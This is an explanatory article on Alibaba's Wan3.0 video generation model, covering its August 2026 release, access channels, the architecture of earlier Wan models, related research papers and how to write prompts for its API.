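# Alibaba's Wan3.0 video generation model

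## What Alibaba released and when

Wan3.0 is a video generation model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. It takes a written description and, optionally, pictures, video clips, sound recordings, an office document or a webpage address, and generates a video of 2 to 30 seconds with speech, music and sound effects. Alibaba released a public beta on 6 August 2026 and formally launched the model on 24 August. Wan3.0 belongs to Wan (Wanxiang, 万相, in Chinese), a family of video models that began with Wan2.1 in 2025.

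Wan3.0 generates video at 30 frames per second in 480p, 720p or 1080p (the height in pixels of a landscape frame). *Wan3.0 Video Generation*, Alibaba Cloud's user guide, lists 1080p as the default. Alibaba sells the model in two versions, Standard and Prime. According to Alibaba Cloud's API reference, *万相3.0-视频生成API参考*, Prime has the same abilities as Standard and is markedly faster.

### The basic concepts

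The simplest way to use such a model is text-to-video, where the user supplies only a prompt, a description in ordinary language. One of Alibaba's sample prompts describes a 20-second chase in which a plush spaceship carries a rabbit, a fox and a crow past planets of yarn, with a furry whale behind them. The model fills in any details the prompt leaves out, such as the animals' faces. In the prompt, the user can also divide the clip into shots, the stretches of video between cuts, and set a start and end time for each.

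Image-to-video gives the user more control over the result. The user's picture becomes the first frame of the clip, and the model generates the motion that follows. If the user also sets the last frame, the model fills in the motion between the two.

A reference image, video or audio file supplies a person, object, style or voice for the new clip. Unlike with a first frame, no frame of the clip has to match it. An example in Alibaba Cloud's documentation combines four images and one video. The character from the video sits on a chair from the first image, holds an object from the second and plays a slow country ballad, while a girl from the third walks past and puts down an object from the fourth. A request can include up to ten reference images, five video clips and five audio clips, but it cannot combine them with a fixed first or last frame.

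The model can also edit a user's own video, for instance by turning the whole picture into clay animation, or extend it by generating what comes before or after it. If the user provides a file or a webpage, the model can turn its content into a video.

Wan3.0 has native audio, meaning it generates sound along with the picture, so users don't have to find or record voices afterwards and match them to the lips. They can write dialogue into the prompt, next to the description of who speaks it. Sound is on by default but can be switched off.

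The model runs on Alibaba's machines, and people can use it through a website or an app. A business that wants many clips will probably use the API, which lets a program send requests. The program submits the prompt and any files and receives a task number. Because a clip takes minutes to make, the program then checks periodically whether the task has finished, and collects a link to the video when it has.

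Alibaba sells access to Wan3.0 but has not released its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, adapt it, and keep using it after the developer changes the price or the rules. Alibaba Cloud did release the weights of an earlier model, Wan2.2, on GitHub and the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and ModelScope. It reported that one version of Wan2.2 could make a five-second 720p clip in several minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

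### From public beta to formal launch

The 6 August beta already had the main features. 凤凰网科技's *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix's technology desk, listed 30-second clips, document input, video extension, and smart duration, which lets the model choose the clip's length. Alibaba also advertised more varied faces, a known problem in AI video, where people in a crowd tend to look alike. The API was only partly open, and Alibaba promised full access soon.

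Eighteen days later came general availability. 凤凰网科技's *阿里云视频生成模型Wan3.0正式上线，单次可生成30秒视频* (2026) relayed Alibaba's account of what had improved in the meantime:

- how closely the model follows instructions
- consistency across shots, so that a character or prop still looks the same after a cut
- the quality of the sound
- video editing

TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, repeated most of this list and also attributed it to Alibaba Cloud. Neither outlet gave before-and-after measurements, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The 30-second limit, the document formats and the list prices were the same on both dates, apart from a launch discount. This suggests that the launch mostly widened access to a model people could already try, and The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn* described it the same way. Reviews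 from the first half of August were based on the beta, so some of the faults they describe may since have been fixed.

The list of places to use the model changed a little between the two dates:

| Channel | 6 August | 24 August |
|---|---|---|
| Model Studio (Bailian in China), Alibaba Cloud's service for using its AI models | Beta | Open |
| The Wan website | Beta | Open |
| Qwen app, Alibaba's AI assistant | Limited rollout | Open |
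| Qwen AI platform, apparently Qwen Cloud in English | Beta, according to The Next Web | Open |
| Qwen's creation tool for desktop computers | Beta | Not listed |
| Wanjing Yike (万镜一刻) | Beta | Not listed |

The table is based on the two Phoenix reports except where it cites another source. The last two channels may well have stayed open, because the list in the August 24 report ended with "and other channels" in Chinese.

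Reports differ on how open the launch was. Phoenix reported that users could try the model from that day. The Next Web called access "still staged", with applications for the beta, an API still rolling out and a members-only site, wan.video, yet to open. It may have been describing the terms of the beta or the situation outside China. For programmers, the question was mostly settled within days. The 27 August version of the API reference lists addresses for sending requests in Beijing, Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia, though a customer's key works only in the region that issued it.

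Other companies resell the model or have put it into their own products. *阿里巴巴推出视频大模型Wan3.0* (文少, 2026) names Flova, Libtv, Jurilu (巨日禄) and Haiyi (海艺) as platforms that offered it from launch day. Outside China, Runware, which sells many developers' models through a single API, lists it on the page *Wan3.0*. Outside platforms may set their own prices and limits, so Alibaba's manuals are reliable only for Alibaba's own channels.

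Alibaba named three early adopters at the launch, 凤凰网科技 reported. They are Tiaoyue Shijie (跳跃视界), which belongs to the company Maiya; JD.com's Lingjing (灵境) platform; and Meitu, best known for its photo-editing apps. JD.com is a surprising adopter because it competes with Alibaba in online retail. 凤凰网科技 reported that all three had connected to Wan3.0 but did not say how much they used it.

Alibaba said people used the beta to make short dramas and films, advertising, tourism promotion and music videos, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Launches AI Video Generation-Model Wan3.0 With Enhanced Capabilities*. 文少 wrote that the model had entered production at scale in short drama, film and advertising, but the model was less than three weeks old at the time and the article gives no production figures. The Next Web thought marketing and corporate communications departments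 were more likely customers because the model accepts documents as input. It also noted that Alibaba's list of uses includes simulated footage for training self-driving cars and robots.

### The business setting

Alibaba launched Wan3.0 on a Monday, a day after announcing a sale of new shares worth about $10 billion. Reuters, in the Deccan Chronicle story, called the sale the largest of its kind by a company already listed in Hong Kong. According to a second Reuters story, BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba shares slide after US$10.2 billion AI share sale* (2026), Alibaba offered 710 million shares at HK$112.70 each, 8.4% below the previous closing price, to pay for chips, AI infrastructure and models. Buyers placed orders for $28 billion, nearly three times the amount on offer. The stock fell by as much as 10.5% that Monday before recovering part of the loss.

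The week before, Alibaba had reported that quarterly earnings were down 75% from a year earlier, which Reuters attributed to soaring capital spending on AI. The Next Web thought Alibaba had deliberately timed the Wan3.0 launch to show investors what their money had produced. That may explain the date of the formal launch, but it explains less about the model itself, which had been in public use for more than two weeks when Alibaba announced the sale. Reuters does not report how much of the money, if any, is for video.

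### What Alibaba has published, and what others have made up

Alibaba has mainly published instructions for using Wan3.0: the guide, the API reference, sample code and a downloadable aid for writing prompts. The API reference has no parameter count, description of the training data or test scores. None of the launch reports from Phoenix, 文少 and The Next Web mentions a technical report, the paper in which a developer explains how it built a model. There were also no independent test results at launch, as The Next Web noted, so every claim about quality that day came from Alibaba or customers it had invited to test the model.

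Alibaba has not released Wan3.0's weights. The Next Web reported this at the launch and said Wan2.2, from July 2025, was the last main Wan model with open weights. In August, Atlas Cloud, a company that resells access to video models, searched everything Alibaba's official Wan-AI account had uploaded to Hugging Face and found no Wan3.0. The three newest entries were variants of Wan2.2-Animate-2, created on 6 August, the day the beta opened. Atlas Cloud benefits if readers conclude that they can't run the model at home, but its check is easy to repeat, and it lists the accounts to search: Wan-AI on Hugging Face and ModelScope, and Wan-Video on GitHub.

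Atlas Cloud adds a rule of thumb that official weights appear on the day of the announcement and come with a licence file. The licence requirement is sound, but the timing is a weaker test because a company can release weights months later, and a search from August cannot rule that out. A GitHub repository such as AlibabaCloud-Official/Wan3.0 needs to contain both the weights and a licence to use them. A promising name is not proof, since a repository can consist of a description and links to a paid service.

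Many webpages are wrong about how Wan3.0 was released. Months before the model was public, Flowith (2026) described it as free to download from Hugging Face and ModelScope under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use and modification, and gave a price for the graphics card needed to run it. A question-and-answer page from Flowith made the same claim about the licence and cited "Alibaba's published documentation" among its sources. Both pages were online by March, when no such documentation for Wan3.0 could have been available. The model they describe has 14 billion parameters, the same as an earlier open Wan model, so somebody most likely took the old specification and changed the version number. A company that relied on these pages to build a product would have neither a model to install nor a valid licence.

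Some of the confusion is more understandable, because the Wan team still releases open models for narrower jobs. In July 2026 it published Wan-Dancer, which makes dance videos about a minute long from music, with weights under Apache 2.0. A community post on Hugging Face, *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*, discussed Wan-Dancer under a heading ending in "for Wan 3.0", although the model builds on the older Wan 2 series. A hurried reader could conclude that Wan3.0 itself was open.

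According to Alibaba Cloud's reference, Wan3.0 produces video at 480p, 720p or 1080p, up to 30 seconds long. Extension does not get around the limit within a single request, because the input video and the new one may not exceed 30 seconds combined. Atlas Cloud nonetheless found that top search results credited the model with native 4K, which has four times as many pixels as 1080p, and some pages from before the release promised 180-second clips. Morphic, another company that offers the model, also states on its product page, *Wan 3.0*, that there is no 4K output and that the weights are not open. A longer or sharper video with Wan3.0's name on it must therefore have gone through further steps, such as joining several clips or enlarging the picture with other software.

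On 20 November 2026, Alibaba Cloud's guide still listed the same two versions, with the same limits of 1080p and 30 seconds. It also listed an extra-wide 21:9 picture format, which had been missing from the API reference in August.

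## How the Wan models work and how they led to Wan3.0

Alibaba has not published the design of Wan3.0, and *Motion Without State* (2026), an October paper on how consistently video models handle motion, cites only its API documentation. Wan2.1 has the fullest public description of any Wan model. Alibaba's Wan team explained it in a long technical report, *Wan* (2025), and released the code and weights. Wan3.0 probably works in broadly the same way, but there were several versions between the two, and Alibaba may have changed any part.

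### The Wan2.1 design

Raw video is too large to generate directly. A clip of 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels, about five seconds at 16 frames a second, contains 97 million colour values. Wan2.1 therefore works on a compressed form of the video. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of small networks trained together. The encoder turns the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder turns the grid back into frames. The encoder divides the height and width by eight and merges each group of four frames into one. It keeps the first frame separate, so it can process a still image as a one-frame video. Each position in the grid holds 16 numbers, which brings the whole clip down to about 2.1 million numbers.

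The grid can't store every small detail, such as individual eyelashes or distant shop signs, so the decoder fills in something plausible. This is probably one reason why video models struggle with small lettering and faraway faces. The compressor can handle long videos because the compressed form of a frame never depends on later frames. The software can therefore process a video in pieces of at most four frames, carrying a few intermediate results from one piece to the next.

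The diffusion transformer generates a video by starting from a grid of random noise and removing the noise in repeated steps until the grid describes the video. It groups the grid into squares of two by two positions and turns each square into a token, which covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. In Wan2.1, the transformer has 14 billion parameters in the larger version and 1.3 billion in the smaller one, while the compressor has 127 million.

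In every layer, a mechanism called attention compares each token with all the others in the clip. A token that shows a hand in the last second can use information from tokens that show the same hand in the first second, which helps the hand keep its shape.

A text encoder, a language model called umT5, turns the prompt into a sequence of up to 512 vectors (lists of numbers). Each layer of the transformer uses these vectors to guide the video toward the description. The Wan team chose umT5 partly because it handles both Chinese and English.

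Training teaches the transformer in which direction to change a noisy grid so that it becomes more like a real video. The team used a method known as flow matching, which minimises this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,x_1,\,c,\,t}\,\big\| u(x_t, c, t; \theta) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2, \qquad x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

Here $x_1$ is the compressed form of a real training video, $c$ is the encoded text that describes it, and $x_0$ is random noise of the same size. The number $t$ runs from 0, where the mixture $x_t$ is pure noise, to 1, where it is clean video. The transformer, with parameters $\theta$, outputs $u$, which should match $x_1 - x_0$, the straight path from the noise to the video. The double bars and the square measure how far off it is. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many videos, descriptions, noise samples and values of $t$, and training adjusts $\theta$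 to minimize that average, $\mathcal{L}$.

For example, suppose one number in the grid has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, and $t$ is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct output is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Three quarters of the path remain, so adding 0.75 × 1.2 to −0.1 gives the clean value, 0.8.

Many different videos fit the same starting noise and prompt, so the best first prediction is a blurry average of them. The software therefore moves only a short way along the predicted path, runs the transformer again on the slightly clearer grid, and repeats until no noise remains. The decoder then turns the grid into frames. The encoder is needed only in training and when the user supplies a picture or a video.

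The Wan team trained Wan2.1's transformer on still images first, because long sequences of frames are slow to process and made training unstable. It then added video at 192 pixels, and later at 480 and 720. The clips were five seconds long at every resolution.

The training data consisted of billions of images and videos from Alibaba's own copyrighted sources and publicly accessible material. The first round of filtering removed about half of the candidates, including blurred footage and AI-generated images. The team had found that generated images could noticeably harm the model even when they made up less than 10% of the data. To teach the model to render text, the team made hundreds of millions of images of Chinese characters on a white background and mixed them with photographs and videos that contained real lettering. According to *Wan*, this made Wan2.1 the first video model that could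 render both Chinese and English text.

### Why long clips are hard to make

The number of tokens depends on the length of the clip and the size of the picture. In the 81-frame example, the first frame stays separate and the other 80 merge in groups of four, which gives 21 compressed frames. At 832 by 480 pixels, each compressed frame contains 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens, so the clip has 21 × 1,560 = 32,760 tokens.

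Wan3.0 makes clips of up to 30 seconds at 30 frames a second, or about 900 frames. Wan2.1's method would turn these into 226 compressed frames. At 1080p, each compressed frame would hold 120 by 68 tokens (1,080 does not divide evenly by 16, so the height rounds up to 1,088). The full clip would have about 1.84 million tokens, 56 times as many as the small clip.

Because attention compares every token with every other, the work grows with the square of their number. A clip of twice the length takes four times as much:

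| Clip | Compressed frames | Tokens | Attention work (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 frames, 832 × 480 | 21 | 32,760 | 1 |
| 30 seconds at 30 frames a second, 832 × 480 | 226 | 352,560 | about 120 |
| 15 seconds at 30 frames a second, 1080p | 113 | 922,080 | about 790 |
| 30 seconds at 30 frames a second, 1080p | 226 | 1,844,160 | about 3,200 |

The rest of the transformer's work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so for short clips the total work rises less steeply than the last column. For long clips, attention accounts for most of the work. *Wan* reports that it takes up to 95% of training time when a sequence reaches a million tokens. At that length, training the 14-billion-parameter model also requires more than 8 terabytes of memory for intermediate results, enough to fill a hundred graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Generating a video takes far less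 memory than training, but the attention work grows just as steeply with the clip's length.

The figures for 30 seconds are illustrative, not measurements of Wan3.0, which may never handle 1.84 million tokens at once. It could generate a small video and then enlarge it. By the table's arithmetic, starting at 832 by 480 would cut the attention work to about a twenty-seventh, though enlarging the video would add some computation. Wan3.0 could also compress the video more. One Wan2.2 model already divides height and width by 16 instead of 8, which, with the same two-by-two grouping, leaves a quarter of the tokens and a sixteenth of the attention work. Other options are to generate the clip in pieces or compare each token with only some of the others. Alibaba has not disclosed which of these methods, if any, Wan3.0 uses.

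### From Wan2.1 to Wan2.7

| Version | Released | Main addition | Maximum length | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | February 2025 | First version with open weights | About 5 seconds | Published |
| Wan2.2 | July 2025 | Two expert networks | About 5 seconds | Published |
| Wan2.5 | Second half of 2025 | Sound | 10 seconds | Not published |
| Wan2.6 | December 2025 | Several shots; people and voices from reference videos | 15 seconds | Not published |
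| Wan2.7 | April 2026 | Editing | Probably 15 seconds | Not published |
| Wan3.0 | August 2026 | Longer clips; document input | 30 seconds | Not published |

Alibaba opened the series on 26 February 2025 with four Wan2.1 models, two for text-to-video and two for image-to-video, as announced in Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Open Sources its AI Models for Video Generation* (2025). The smallest needed about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on many home computers.

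Wan2.2 changed the transformer in its two larger models, giving each model two expert networks. One is used in the early steps, when the grid is mostly noise, and sets the layout of the scene. The other is used in the later steps and works on details and textures. Language models that use this technique, called a mixture of experts, usually choose an expert for each token, but in Wan2.2 the choice depends on how much noise is left, as *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains. The two experts have 27 billion parameters in total, but only 14 billion are used in any one step. Each step therefore takes about as much computation as in the large Wan2.1 model, although a computer has to store nearly twice as many parameters.

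Alibaba Cloud said it also trained Wan2.2 on 65.6% more images and 83.2% more videos than Wan2.1. The training data included labels for lighting, composition and colour, which let users ask for a particular cinematic look. Because both the data and the network changed, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the experts.

The Wan models gained sound in stages. The Wan2.1 report already described an add-on for generating audio. In August 2025 the Wan team released Wan2.2-S2V, which makes a video to match a sound recording, according to Wan2.2's readme file, *Wan*. Wan2.5 then produced picture and sound together, including several voices, music and effects, in clips of up to ten seconds at 1080p. In Alibaba's demonstration video, drumming often drifted out of time with the music and faces changed, as reported in The Decoder's *Alibabas Wan2.5-Preview lets users turn photos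 and text prompts into videos*. Alibaba said it had trained Wan2.5 using human feedback (people's judgements of the model's output), but it published no technical report.

The next version, Wan2.6, made it easier to tell a story. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.6 Series Enabling Everyone to Star in Videos* (2025) describes clips with several shots and a model that takes a person, animal or object from a reference video and places it in a new scene. The model also copies any voice in the reference. Users could put themselves into a clip or have two characters talk to each other. The maximum clip length rose to 15 seconds.

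Wan2.7 let users change an existing video by describing the edit. Wan2.1-VACE, an open model for creating and editing video that Alibaba released in May 2025, could already do this. The 15 seconds in the table for Wan2.7 is an inference from a paper that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab published in July 2026, after Wan2.7 came out. The paper gave a range of 5 to 15 seconds for leading video models, including Wan.

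Wan3.0 doubled the maximum video length again, so the limit grew sixfold between July 2025 and August 2026. At the same picture size and frame rate, a model built like Wan2.1 would need 36 times as much computation for attention. Alibaba must have used much more computing power or a more efficient method, and most likely some of both.

#### Why the later versions are closed

Alibaba does not seem to have explained why it stopped publishing the weights of its main video models. It had not answered requests to release Wan2.5's code when The Decoder wrote about the model. More than 100 developers supported a GitHub request for the Wan2.5 weights, according to the newsletter AI Central, but Alibaba did not release them. The Wan2.6 announcement lists where users can get access but does not mention weights.

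Alibaba most likely kept the Wan2.5 weights private to protect its revenue. It charges for the model by the second, and if the weights were public, any cloud company could sell the same model for less. The newsletter AI Central describes the change as part of a wider move at Alibaba, which also kept newer language and image models closed. Lack of interest in the open versions is an unlikely explanation, since Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 had more than 30 million downloads by AI Central's count.

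AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported that Alibaba had publicly promised to keep releasing new Wan versions openly. If the report is accurate, Alibaba has kept the promise only for specialised models. One of these is Wan2.2-Animate-2, which came out at about the same time as the Wan3.0 beta and makes a character from a picture copy the movements in a video. *Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides default settings for eight data-centre processors.

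Wan2.2 is an open model, but according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* entry, there is no explicit description of where its training data came from, so outsiders can't check what the model was trained on.

### What the 2026 papers suggest about Wan3.0

In the summer of 2026, Alibaba researchers published papers on three related systems. WanSong generates songs, Wan-Dancer makes dance videos from music, and Wan-Streamer produces an on-screen character who talks with the user in real time. The papers came out shortly before or around the time of the Wan3.0 beta, so people searched them for clues about Wan3.0.

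*Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*, the community post on Hugging Face, argued a week before the beta that all three shared a new "hybrid-MMDiT" backbone on which Wan3.0 would build. This is a diffusion transformer that puts text and media tokens into one sequence. Some of its layers have separate parameters for each kind of token, and the others share them. The papers themselves don't support the claim:

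- WanSong does use a hybrid-MMDiT. It also keeps one parameter-saving choice from Wan2.1.
- Wan-Dancer starts from Wan's older image-to-video model, with the same umT5 text encoder, and adds a part that processes music.
- Wan-Streamer is a single transformer that starts from a language model and works strictly forward in time.

The post also overlooked Wan2.5, Wan2.6 and Wan2.7, so it treated sound as a sign of a new generation when Alibaba was already selling models with sound. It suggested that Wan3.0 might make videos lasting minutes and would probably be open, but both guesses were wrong. Its estimate of at least 30 billion parameters was WanSong's 25 billion plus an allowance for video. The post did warn that the three projects might be unrelated to Wan3.0.

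#### Sound

The papers are more useful for showing which methods Alibaba's researchers had working by mid-2026. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes compressing stereo sound into about 43 tokens a second. At that rate, thirty seconds of sound would take about 1,300 tokens, less than a thousandth of the 1.84 million in the video illustration. If Wan3.0 handles sound similarly, the soundtrack adds almost nothing to the sequence length, and the difficulty is in making the sound fit the picture.

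*Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026) describes one transformer that removes noise from sound and picture together, using the current state of both for each prediction. Speech and lip movements form at the same time, so they do not need to be matched up later. Wan2.5 also combined text, images, video and audio in a single system, according to The Decoder. Joint generation is therefore the most likely design for Wan3.0, although a separate sound model that takes the finished video as input could also produce a clip with a matching soundtrack.

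WanSong also had a problem that could affect any model that generates both dialogue and music. When one token held both the singing and the accompaniment, the singing crowded out the accompaniment. Stronger guidance, a setting that pushes the output closer to the prompt, made the words clearer but the instruments weaker. Chen and colleagues solved this by having the model output the two separately. Whether Wan3.0 separates speech from music internally is unknown.

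In the same paper, compressing songs twice as hard, which halved the number of sound tokens, raised the rate of pronunciation errors from 15.0% to 19.2% and lowered expert listeners' average score from 3.2 to 2.1 out of 5. Combining neighbouring tokens in pairs instead gave an error rate of 20.6%. These results are for songs, but they suggest that Alibaba could not have reached 30 seconds of video through stronger compression alone without losing some quality.

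#### Length

*Wan-Dancer* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes dance videos of up to 160 seconds at 720p and 30 frames a second. It works in two passes, each with 50 steps of noise removal. The first pass generates 38 keyframes, spread over the whole piece of music, to fix the choreography and the dancer's appearance. The second fills in the motion around them in five-second segments, which different processors can generate at the same time, and joins the segments together.

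This keeps attention work roughly proportional to the video's length. A 160-second video divides into 32 segments, and tokens in one segment don't have to be compared with those in another, so attention takes about one thirty-second of the work of a single pass over the whole video, plus the work for the keyframes.

Wan3.0 could use a similar plan, but the evidence is thin. Wan-Dancer was trained on about 200 hours of dance footage in five genres, and the music sets the rhythm and length of each video from the start. A short film with cuts, dialogue and changes of place is a different task. Huang and colleagues compared Wan-Dancer only with two other dance generators, which doesn't test how well the method would work for general video. It scored 8.46 for dance quality, against 6.23 and 6.06 for the others. The 30-second limit also counts slightly against the idea, because a model that fills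 in segments between keyframes could continue for longer, though Alibaba may have set the limit for reasons of quality or cost.

#### Generating in real time

Wan-Streamer generates video four frames, or 160 milliseconds, at a time and responds within about 200 milliseconds, not counting network delays. It is this fast partly because its frames are small. The first version produced frames of 192 by 336 pixels, and *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026) raised this to 640 by 368 by spreading the work over several processors. A 1080p frame has almost nine times as many pixels as a v0.2 frame.

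Each unit in Wan-Streamer depends only on what came before it, which is a poor fit for Wan3.0 functions such as generating the footage that leads up to an existing clip or filling in the motion between a fixed first and last frame. Both are easier for a model like Wan2.1, whose attention covers the whole clip in both directions. Because of these functions, and because Wan3.0 takes minutes to make a clip, it seems unlikely that Alibaba simply scaled up Wan-Streamer.

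Wan3.0 may have used Wan-Streamer's training method even if it did not use its design. *Video = World + Event Stream* (Lianghua Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training the third version of Wan-Streamer on ordinary videos with two-part descriptions. One part covers what stays the same, such as the setting, the characters' looks and the sound of their voices. The other lists events with their times, including movements and spoken words. A prompt for Wan3.0 can have much the same form, with a description of the characters followed by timed shots. This similarity is consistent with Wan3.0 having used the method but does not show that it did, because timed descriptions would help in training any model that makes several shots.

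#### The image model as a clue

A fourth paper may reveal more about Alibaba's commercial models. *Wan-Image* (2026), from April, describes Wan2.7-Image, an image generator that the company already offered on its website. It has four main components:

- A prompt enhancer clarifies what the user asked for.
- A planner, which is a language model that can also read images, works out what the picture should contain.
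- A visualizer, which is a diffusion transformer, generates the picture.
- A refiner sharpens the details and raises the resolution to as much as 4K.

A similar arrangement is plausible in Wan3.0 because it accepts slides, spreadsheets and webpages. Something has to read these and decide what to show before the video is generated, and a language model is the obvious candidate. Members of the Wan team have also continued to work on prompt rewriting for video, with Zhu, Shao and colleagues, in *WanPE* (2026).

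The refiner matters for the token calculation because it means the Wan team had already built a commercial system that generates a picture and then enlarges it. Doing the same for video is harder, since any detail the refiner adds has to stay the same from one frame to the next or it will flicker. But the saving would be much larger than for a single image, so a refiner is one of the more likely ways Wan3.0 reaches 30 seconds at 1080p.

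## Making a clip from a prompt, images, video and audio

A request to Wan3.0 consists of a prompt, any attached files and a few settings. The procedure below is for Alibaba's own API. Resellers offer mostly the same options but change some names, defaults and limits.

### Choosing the task

The same model handles every task. Alibaba Cloud's software uses the labels on the attached files and the wording of the prompt to determine which task the user wants.

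| Task | What to attach | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | Nothing | The whole scene |
| First frame | One picture | The motion and the camera movement |
| First and last frame | Two pictures | What happens between them |
| Reference | Images, video clips or audio clips | Who does what, naming each file |
| Editing | A video, plus images or audio if needed | The change, with a word such as "replace" or "remove" |
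| Extension | A video, plus images or audio if needed | What happens next or before, with a word such as "extend" or "continue" |

A reference request can also include one document or webpage.

The last three tasks all label the input video `reference_video`, so the model can distinguish them only by the prompt. If a user attaches a clip of a woman and writes "she walks along a beach", the model could reasonably put her in a new scene, change the background of the clip or continue it. Starting the prompt with "Edit the video" or "Extend Video 1" is safer.

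### Writing the prompt

Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation prompt guide* gives a formula for each kind of request. The simplest formula combines a subject, a scene and a motion. A fuller prompt adds the lighting, shot size, camera angle, camera movement and visual style. When a picture supplies the first frame, it already shows the subject and the setting, so the prompt only needs to describe the motion and the camera.

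When a prompt leaves details open, the results can be unexpected. In the *Wan 3 Prompt Guide*, a test of five clips by the reseller Segmind, the prompt "A chef making ramen" produced five different shots in five seconds, none of which showed the chef's face. A much longer prompt, which described the chef, the room and the light and asked for a medium close-up with a slow push in, produced one continuous shot with the face in view. Segmind credits the camera directions for removing the cuts, but the long prompt also changed many other things, and Segmind made only one clip per prompt. A more direct way to avoid cuts is to include "Generate single shot." in the prompt, as Alibaba Cloud recommends in a note on Wan2.7.

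Runware's *Prompting Wan 3.0* lists these camera directions as reliable: a locked camera, a push-in, a pull-back, a pan or tilt, an orbit around the subject and handheld tracking. Runware says the camera tends to drift slightly without any direction, so a user who wants a still frame should ask for one.

The prompt also controls the sound. For speech, Alibaba Cloud suggests giving the exact line, followed by the emotion, tone, speed, voice quality and accent. If the prompt contains no lines, the model may invent some, which users can prevent by adding "No dialogue." They can also add "No background music.", which is useful for clips that will be joined, since the music would otherwise change at every join. Runware also advises describing the speaker, so that the right person's lips move, and adding "no subtitles" to keep the spoken words from appearing on screen.

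Segmind's rule of thumb for dialogue is 2.5 seconds of speech in a five-second clip. In one clip of that length, it measured when the sound got louder and found that two short sentences, totaling eight words, ran from about 1 second to 3.25 seconds. Segmind did not check whether the model pronounced the words correctly.

#### A timed prompt

For a clip with several shots, the user describes the whole video first and then gives each shot a number, a time range and its content. Alibaba Cloud advises 4 to 6 seconds per shot, which means five to seven shots in a 30-second clip. A 15-second prompt could look like this:

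> Overall: A realistic scene in a small clock repair shop on a rainy afternoon, lit by a warm desk lamp. The clockmaker is a woman in her sixties with short white hair and a green apron. No background music, no subtitles.
>
> Shot 1 [0–5 s]: Wide shot, fixed camera. The clockmaker lowers a brass gear into an open clock with tweezers. Rain taps on the window.
>
> Shot 2 [5–10 s]: Close-up of the clock, slow push in. The gear begins to turn, and the clock starts to tick.
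>
> Shot 3 [10–15 s]: Medium close-up of the clockmaker, fixed camera. She looks up, smiles and says quietly, in a slightly hoarse voice: "There you are. Only forty years late."

The first paragraph contains everything that should stay the same after a cut. The user also has to set the clip's length to 15 seconds, because the API defaults to 5 seconds.

Segmind tried a prompt of this kind with cuts at 3 and 6 seconds in a ten-second clip. The cuts came almost exactly where the prompt put them, and the chef's apron and the lighting stayed consistent from shot to shot. This was a single clip, but it shows that the model can follow time ranges. It also shows that the model can produce shots shorter than the 4 to 6 seconds Alibaba advises, so that range is a guideline rather than a technical limit. Runware recommends 5 to 8 seconds for each event and warns that the model may rush or drop events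 if there are too many.

Prompts can be in Chinese or English and up to 20,000 characters long. Alibaba Cloud's API cuts off anything beyond that. Some resellers set a lower limit, such as 5,000 characters at Picsart, a photo-editing company.

### Prompt rewriting

By default, a language model rewrites the prompt before Wan3.0 generates the video (the `prompt_extend` setting in the API). Alibaba Cloud reports that rewriting clearly improves results for short prompts but takes extra time. The API returns the finished video with the original prompt but not the rewritten one, so the user can't check what the video generator received.

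The Wan team described a rewriting model of its own, WanPE, in September 2026. The usual way to build a rewriter is to have a language model add detail to short requests. Zhu and colleagues argue that this produces the wrong kind of text. Video generators learn from real videos paired with descriptions, so they work best with prompts that resemble those descriptions. In simplified notation, the paper's ideal rewriter produces each possible text with this probability:

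$$P(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} R(y) / Z_x & \text{if } y \text{ keeps every requirement in } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the user's request and $y$ is a possible rewritten prompt. $R(y)$ is the probability of $y$ among descriptions of real videos, and $Z_x$ scales the probabilities so they sum to 1. A good rewrite therefore reads like a description of a real video and keeps everything the user asked for unchanged.

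The team trained WanPE in two stages, one for each requirement. In the first stage, it collected about 1.05 million real clips of up to 30 seconds. A captioning model described each clip shot by shot, with times, camera movements, dialogue and sound. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then wrote a request that a user might have made for each clip, imitating examples written by people. WanPE learned to turn these requests into the descriptions.

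The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 15,000 prompts. WanPE wrote several versions of each prompt, and Alibaba's language model Qwen3.7-Max scored how well each version preserved the request. Training then made WanPE more likely to produce the higher-scoring versions. This stage made the rewrites much more accurate, cutting the largest WanPE model's failure rate from 36.9% to 2.8% as judged by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

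#### How much rewriting helped

Zhu and colleagues tested WanPE with Wan3.0's video generator on 249 requests written by people. Sixty experts in film professions such as directing, screenwriting and cinematography made about 11,000 blind comparisons between pairs of videos. For each pair they could prefer one video, call both good or call both poor. The score is

$$S = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{win}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{both good}}}{N}$$

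where $N$ is the number of comparisons a method took part in. A method that won 40 of 100 comparisons and tied as "both good" in another 20 would score 50. The largest WanPE model, with 397 billion parameters, had these results:

| Clip length | Original request | Rewritten by WanPE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 46.08 | 56.74 | 10.66 |
| 10 seconds | 33.63 | 49.91 | 16.28 |
| 15 seconds | 30.59 | 49.43 | 18.84 |
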